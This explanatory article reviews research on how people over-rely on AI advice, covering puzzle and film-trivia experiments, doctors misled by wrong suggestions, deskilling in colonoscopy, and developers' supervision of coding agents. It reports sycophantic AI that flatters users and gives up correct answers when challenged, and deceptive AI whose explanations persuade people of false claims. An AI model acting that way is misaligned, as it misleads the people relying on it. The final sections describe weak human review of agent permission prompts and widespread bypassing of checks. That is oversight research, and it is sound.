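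Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. The AI assistant in their study was wrong about half the time, far more often than a real one would be on such short puzzles, and nobody warned the participants. Many of those who followed it may therefore have used a sensible strategy, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

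The first study shows how much an assistant's error rate matters. Right advice raised people's scores by 25 points and wrong advice lowered them by 14. People with the assistant averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people responded to advice in the same way whatever the assistant's accuracy, having it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would average about 69%. But this calculation treats every puzzle as equally important, and one missed £5,000 deadline can outweigh many right answers about trivial clauses.

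### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether AI advice changes this decision. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer. Participants could leave any question blank or say that they didn't know.

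In the first experiment, people without the assistant declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The live assistant had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved earlier. The figures were then 44% and 3%. Advice also affected people who hadn't asked for it. In another experiment, it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines. Without payment for accuracy, people declined 35% of the questions when they saw no advice and 1% when they did.

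Across the unpaid conditions, people without the assistant got 27.5% of the questions right, while people with it got 9.2% right. Some participants must have abandoned answers that they knew or could have guessed. The effect on confidence was even larger in the one experiment that measured it. Unpaid participants without the assistant had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% right, so the two roughly matched. Those with the assistant had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10% right.

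Participants in the unpaid conditions gained nothing by declining to answer, because wrong answers carried no penalty. In three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues therefore paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Under this rule, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that reminded people of the rule before every question, those with the assistant got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, which implies an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without the assistant got 27% right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, which implies an average loss of about 3 cents.

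Payment made people more careful. In the same experiment, they consulted the assistant on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 without payment, and got more answers right. But they still declined far fewer questions than people without the assistant. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken payment's effect on how often people declined questions, but found no evidence that it did.

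The participants may have been willing to say "I don't know" but believed that they knew. Under this payment rule, someone who is 75% sure of an answer should give it, so the mistake was being so sure. The experiments don't show how people would behave with an assistant that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

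### Fluent and confident wording

One explanation for such confidence is the way AI systems write. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw says that AI speaks with confidence and shows few signs of doubt. The article argues that human experts hedge and sometimes admit they don't have the answer, which prompts listeners to evaluate what they say. An employee who hears "I think it's 30 days, but check" from a colleague will probably open the contract, but an AI summary that states the notice period as a fact doesn't prompt her to do so.

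Shaw and Nave's experiments can't test this explanation, because their assistant sounded confident whether it was right or wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that fluency lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to answer, but acknowledge that people might instead trust AI in general, or find it easier to commit to an answer once someone has supplied one.

There is better evidence that adding an argument makes a wrong answer more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) compared bare verdicts on news headlines and trivia, such as "This is false", with verdicts that came with a reason. Deceptive systems that gave reasons convinced people more than honest ones did. Reasons normally help readers check a claim, but an AI system can produce a plausible reason for a false claim as easily as for a true one.

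Conversation seems to add to the effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes before answering again. The assistant argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. Conversations were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint that named the same answer. But a conversation takes longer and lets the assistant respond to objections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

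### Agreement with the user

Many assistants tend to agree with their users, flatter them and avoid challenging their views, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with a hypothetical chat and one with a live chat. After a sycophantic exchange, people rated the model as more capable, reliable and moral. Their ratings of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions were 13% higher than in the comparison condition. That difference is modest, and it measures only what people intended to do after a single exchange.

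Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth unchanged. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the unchanged version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. A user who objects to a correct answer may therefore get a wrong one that matches her view, and take the agreement as confirmation.

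Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and had another 198 each use one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary version. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 2025 experiments. On one standard test, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version.

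Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails, so these ratings are not evidence that people accept more of a sycophantic model's answers. But people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the ordinary one. A developer that judged its models only by user ratings could still end up with the less accurate one, because users would rate it higher.

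An assistant's agreement can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from what she sees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines an assistant that picks true examples to fit the user's hypothesis. Suppose a user thinks a set is equally likely to contain only even numbers or all whole numbers, and it in fact contains all whole numbers. She asks the assistant for three examples, gets 4, 10 and 26, and assumes it picked them at random from the set. Three random whole numbers would all be even only one time in eight, so she raises the probability of her even-number hypothesis from 50% to about 89%. But the assistant picked even numbers because she had mentioned them, and would have done so whichever hypothesis was true. The examples were correct but gave her no evidence for either hypothesis.

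The paper also tested this by asking people to find the rule behind sequences of numbers. Sycophantic help made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answers, whereas random examples showed them numbers that fitted the true rule but not their guesses. Checking each of the assistant's statements would not have protected them, because the problem was what it left out.

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. They analysed past conversations, so flattery might not have caused the success. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that he thinks sycophancy contributes to cognitive surrender, but his experiments with Nave did not vary how agreeable the assistant was.

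### The effort of checking

Users who want to save time have a reason to skip checking. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied how willing people were to check the output of a system that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews. AI agents draft the search terms, summaries and reports, and the system pauses at certain checkpoints until the researcher makes a decision. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) said they would trust the AI summaries and reports without further human checking.

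Islam and colleagues relied on participants' reports of what they would do and did not observe them doing it. The answer still matters because someone is supposed to have read the evidence behind a literature review. The system can make a researcher stop at a checkpoint, but she can still press the button without opening a paper.

Shaw and Nave found that time pressure did little to change how often people accepted wrong answers. Participants who consulted the assistant followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with a 30-second limit and 74.6% without it. If effort were the main reason for accepting wrong answers, they should have accepted more under the limit. The limit had a larger effect on what happened when people rejected an answer. The share of wrong answers that they rejected and replaced with the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, while the share they replaced with another wrong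 answer rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. In these cases, people doubted the assistant but also needed time to solve the puzzle.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, did better when the assistant was wrong. In the first study, they also consulted it less. But the trait did not reliably predict whether people followed the assistant's advice once they had asked for it, so part of their advantage may have come from working on the puzzle themselves. None of these results separates the effort of checking from the ability to check.

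### Confidence in oneself

A user who is sure of her own answer has more reason to reject advice that contradicts it. Jones and colleagues found evidence of this. Their assistant was more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answers. It persuaded less confident people of false answers about as easily as true ones. They had deliberately chosen questions that people were often unsure about or got wrong. In a preliminary test, people got 47% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

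General trust in AI and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, also predicted whether people accepted an AI's answer. In Shaw and Nave's first study, the odds of following a wrong answer more than tripled with each standard deviation of higher trust and fell by about three quarters with each standard deviation of higher fluid intelligence. These are correlations, and the experiments did not randomly vary participants' self-confidence.

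Having an assistant also changes how confident people are, which makes confidence a worse guide to when to check an answer. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong. A confidence rating 10 points higher was still associated with 22% higher odds of being correct, so a user who feels unsure despite the assistant's answer has reason to check it.

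### Past successes and the need for feedback

People might also accept an AI system's answer because its earlier ones were good. Jones and colleagues tested this by having an assistant argue for the right answer in all, half or none of four conversations. They then measured whether it could persuade the participant in a fifth conversation.

In their first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Those whose assistant had always been right moved further towards its fifth answer than those whose assistant had been right half the time. The fifth answer was false for 24 of the students with the reliable assistant, and they moved towards it about as far as that group did overall. A good record made the assistant more persuasive but did not help students notice when it was wrong.

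Across the experiments in which people learned the correct answers, they accepted advice from consistently helpful assistants 67% of the time and from consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People had not learned to distrust the assistant after four wrong arguments in a row, even though they had discussed each question with it for several minutes.

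This also helps explain the results of paying people for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without telling people which answers were right, and saw only modest improvements. In Jones and colleagues' study, people adjusted to the assistant's track record once they had feedback. Feedback may therefore explain much of the large improvement in Shaw and Nave's third study, though the tasks differed too much for a firm comparison.

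Even with feedback, people relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversations and did so less only when it proved wrong. Good experiences with AI elsewhere may have shaped their expectations, although the experiments don't show where those expectations came from. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes that students who routinely hand problems to generative AI develop a habit of doing so without reflection, and that trust speeds this up. If so, good experiences on easy tasks could lead people to accept answers on harder ones, which is a failure of what Lee and See call specificity.

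What people say about AI may not reveal these expectations. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some participants said they trusted health information less when it was labeled as AI, and that they valued a professional's training and experience with real cases. Yet in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people accepted advice from AI assistants 83% of the time and from human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants with no special expertise, and the questions were not about health, so people might still prefer a doctor to an AI for health advice. But a record of good advice also helped the AI assistants more than it helped the human advisers.

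In ordinary use, people rarely get feedback as quickly as in these experiments. The employee would count the wrong summary as another success until she tried to cancel the contract.

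## What happens to professionals' judgement when they work with AI?

Few participants in the puzzle and film experiments had special knowledge of the subject. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis can compare it with years of her own cases, so she ought to notice more easily when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors wrong advice.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as much or as little as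 they liked. Half, chosen at random, received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

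These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. It also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course.

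### How far experience protects

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows who is most likely to follow wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

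| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not learn that its junior radiologists were far more likely to be misled by wrong suggestions. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A real product would probably make fewer errors than the 12 in 40 in this study, but each error might be no easier to catch. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a good record made an assistant more persuasive when it was wrong.

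Doctors did better in a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who know the theory but have seen fewer patients, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

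Xu interprets this to mean that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence. But physicians deferred to the tool more when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when it came with an explanation. This may be one reason the physicians in Pakistan did worse, since nothing required them to reach a diagnosis before consulting ChatGPT. The tasks also differed, and a skin condition may be easier to judge independently than a long written case.

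### Right advice that professionals reject

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong answers from the AI were its own mistakes. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

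In 171 of these decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and the system's was right. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of them (64.3%) and did not in the other 61. In another 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%) and gave it up in 17. Physicians therefore missed more correct answers through underreliance than through overreliance, mainly because the system was right much more often than it was wrong.

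These counts imply that the system was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians would have done better by accepting all its answers, and they fell short of what Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline. Someone who always chose correctly between the physician's answer and the system's would have been right 94% of the time, so the physicians' knowledge could have improved on the system's accuracy if they had known when to use it.

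Chanda and colleagues consider it more dangerous for a physician to abandon a right answer than to keep a wrong one. A hospital may feel more responsible for an error that its software introduced, but a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if the doctor made the error without the software. Also, everyone in the study answered first alone and then with the system, so some of the improvement could have come from taking another look at the question.

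*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model. With the model, they corrected 477 diagnoses that they had gotten wrong without it, and 91.3% of their 5,264 diagnoses were right. About 460 were still wrong, although the model's own prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. If the trial judged the model and the pathologists by the same standard, the pathologists made at least about 340 of these errors after the model had shown them the right answer.

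Some doctors both overrely and underrely on the same system. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 67 incorrect outputs from one reasoning model and distrusted 37 correct ones. Underreliance also leads to worse decisions outside medicine. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

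Experience helps professionals resist wrong advice from AI, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice. When a doctor disagrees with an AI system that is right more often than she is, her confidence in her own answer is a good guide to whether to override the system only if she is more confident in the cases where she is right.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

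Most of those experiments predate today's language models, but a trial that Goh and colleagues published the same year fits the pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases and half of the physicians had access to a language model. Those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Underreliance may not explain all of this gap, since some physicians may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did and so never saw its best answer.

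Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with an AI system than with conventional resources, whether the system gave the first or second opinion. A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic outcomes, although the effects vary and publication bias may inflate them. But neither of the two trials showed that doctors with a model did better than the model alone.

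These results are not enough to show that hospitals should let models diagnose alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations. In a written case, somebody has already questioned the patient and selected the facts, and a doctor may contribute more when she has to do that herself. The trials do undermine the common argument for human oversight that a doctor and a model together will be more accurate than either alone. The two together can be more accurate, but only if the doctor knows when to prefer her own answer.

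### Does skill survive regular use?

All these studies measured judgement on a single occasion. A professional who uses AI every day might gradually lose the ability to work without it, or to notice its errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience,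 and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients, compared with 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused the fall. Choosing AI days at random makes those days comparable with the other days in the same period, but doesn't make the patients comparable with those examined before. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial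 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) also thinks the two groups of patients probably still differ after the adjustments. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, because three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues make much the same point when they argue that the passage of time alone doesn't explain the result. They suggest that doctors who are used to the system become less motivated and focused without it. Such a lapse might disappear within days of switching the system off for good, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

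In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
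|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues measured it while the doctors were still using AI on other days. However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%.

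Okumura and colleagues followed a single Japanese centre for three years and reported no decline in detection without AI (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). However, doctors may have improved with practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. A published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors at the same centre found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI as in the group with it. The letter suggests that the system may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Missing serious growths in this way would be an omission error made while using AI, which a test of doctors' unaided skill would not detect.

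### Skills that beginners may never acquire

Someone who learns a task with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that an experienced colleague might lose. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz, about three quarters of a standard deviation. They didn't finish the task significantly faster, so they seem to have learned less without saving time.

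Because access to the assistant was assigned at random, the lower average score among developers who had it is fairly good evidence that it reduced learning in this setting. Shen and Tamkin also reviewed screen recordings and found that developers who engaged actively with the assistant tended to learn more than those who delegated the work to it. This comparison is weaker evidence because the developers chose how to use the assistant. The keenest learners might have engaged more, and might also have scored higher without AI. The experiment tested how developers learned new material, so it isn't evidence that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

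Other experiments have produced conflicting average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a group of 2026 trials with 1,222 participants in total. AI assistance improved their immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Students who had access to AI while learning scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a later test and kept a smaller advantage a week later. Excluding students who broke the test's rules left a gain of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them.

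In that experiment too, students who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. These results are consistent with people learning more when they do the thinking themselves. But people in these comparisons weren't randomly assigned to ask for explanations or solutions, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of person who asks for each.

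### Why the loss is hard to see

A manager who looks only at finished work may not notice that someone's skill has declined, because the AI system still does most of the work well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one of them has learned from it.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to request its help, and then without it again. They performed better with AI than they did afterwards on their own. In the last phase, people who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

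Suppose the employee with the contract summaries at first catches 70% of the assistant's errors, but after two years of mostly accepting its answers she catches only 20%. The assistant is still right about 98% of renewal clauses. The share of contracts with a wrong deadline rises from 0.6% to 1.6%, which at 50 contracts a year is one extra error every two years. Neither she nor her manager is likely to notice.

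Her checks are also worth less. On a £5,000 contract, a check now prevents only £20 of expected loss and takes £20 worth of her time. If her skill declines any further, it makes sense for her to stop checking and lose what practice she had left. Decisions that are each reasonable can still leave the company with nobody who can spot the errors.

The full loss appears only when the professional has to take over from the AI. Stepping in is difficult after only monitoring a system. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, which Bainbridge described in control rooms.

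Researchers could detect the Polish decline only because the centres switched their AI system off on some days. Before the system was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without. A manager who saw only the later figures would think that AI had raised detection by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

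Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without knowing whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals largely avoids this problem by comparing whole facilities. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Regular use of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the lower rates at the comparison sites.

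### Which skills can people safely give up?

Losing some skills may be worthwhile. Few people who own a calculator can still work out a square root by hand, and they could put the hours of practice to better use. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers report learning new programming languages less often or less deeply, but getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do, and 36.9% described work they could not do before. Both findings rely on developers' own accounts, and people who have lost a skill may not know it.

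Giving up a skill is safest when the user doesn't need it to judge the result. An employee who forgets how to summarise a forty-page contract can still check the notice period if she can find and understand the renewal clause. Checking code is harder, because a programmer may need much of the knowledge she would have used to write it. If she approves code she can't follow, she has given up checking it as well as writing it. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers' judgement has to keep up.

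Whether professionals need to keep a skill themselves also depends on what happens when the AI system fails. An employee who uses AI to read contracts can wait out a day-long outage or ask the company's lawyer to read the contract. A doctor halfway through an examination cannot wait, so she has to keep the skill herself. Relying on the lawyer works only if he still reads contracts without AI. If everyone hands the same task to AI, each assuming that someone else can still do it, the company can end up with no backup. It can check for this by occasionally having a few people do the task without AI and comparing the results with their earlier ones.

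The trade-off between AI's benefits and its effect on skill is harder to judge for trainees. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI mainly to less experienced doctors, because they were the ones who found more growths with it. But in Xu's study, experienced doctors best resisted wrong advice, and they had gained that experience largely without AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no loss of skill among their less experienced doctors, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the system was removed. All seven had also done at least 100 before the study began, so the results are limited evidence about doctors who have used AI since their first examination.

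## How well do people supervise AI agents that act for them?

The doctors in these studies were mostly judging advice, whereas an agent acts unless someone stops it. Suppose the employee's company replaces her contract assistant with an agent that reads supplier contracts, updates the register and sends renewal or cancellation notices. She still has to judge whether a notice period is right, but she also has to decide what the agent may do without asking her and spot when it is about to do something she doesn't want.

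Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' actions through the public API of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer, so a bad command can delete work or send confidential files to a stranger.

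### Five ways to supervise an agent

The employee can set limits before the agent starts, such as letting it read only the contracts folder and blocking emails to anyone outside the company. Software can enforce these limits even when she isn't paying attention, but she has to guess what the agent will need. She can also ask for a plan and approve or change it. This lets her correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, although she can't tell from a step such as "notify the suppliers" which suppliers the agent will contact or what it will write to them.

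Once the agent is working, she can approve each action through permission prompts. The prompts show her the actual notice and its recipient, but each one interrupts her. She can instead watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong, which works only if she reacts before the notice goes out. Or she can review everything at the end, after the notices have gone out.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent systems in real use. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 let users write rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during the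 work, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 50.5% set constraints beforehand. Some used more than one of these methods. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by a different Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. If users confirm only at the end, an early mistake can spoil all the later steps and force a restart.

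### What a 97% approval rate means

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex.

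The approval rate can't establish that by itself, just as a judge's override rate can't show whether she overrides well. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who rejects 3% is rejecting mostly harmless ones. The 39% doesn't prove careful review either, because a plan contains many choices that a user might dislike, and rejecting it may just be her way of asking for a change. The contrast does show that people can respond quite differently to the same product depending on what it asks them to judge.

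Many users avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Almost half of command-line users have written standing rules that allow some shell commands, and many of these rules allow nearly any command. For these users, the realistic alternative to approving commands carelessly may be letting them run without approval.

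### Which requests developers read

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

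About three quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is roughly what the checking rule recommends.

Still, people who supervise one part of an agent's work carefully may not supervise the rest as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because some actions leave no trace in it. For example, an agent can read a file of passwords without changing any code.

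The 61% figure makes supervision look worse than it is, because it includes developers who often approved only one of the seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share of all developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than others, for six of the seven types of action. These are correlations, and people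 who take more risks may run into more incidents, but the results give little reason to expect that telling users about accidents will make them read prompts.

How much freedom an agent gets also seems to depend more on the person than on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Average differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and average differences between activities explained 2.1%. Most of the rest could reflect measurement error or developers' individual reasons for treating tasks differently. Even so, developers evidently agree little on which activities need close supervision. For security and compliance work, 39% of them gave agents high autonomy, not so far below the 53% who did so for testing.

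Both surveys used volunteers, who may remember themselves as more careful than they were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

### Catching a planted command

Anthropic tested how well people review an AI agent's requests for permission by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews an agent's proposed action before it takes effect, blocked 89% of the same commands.

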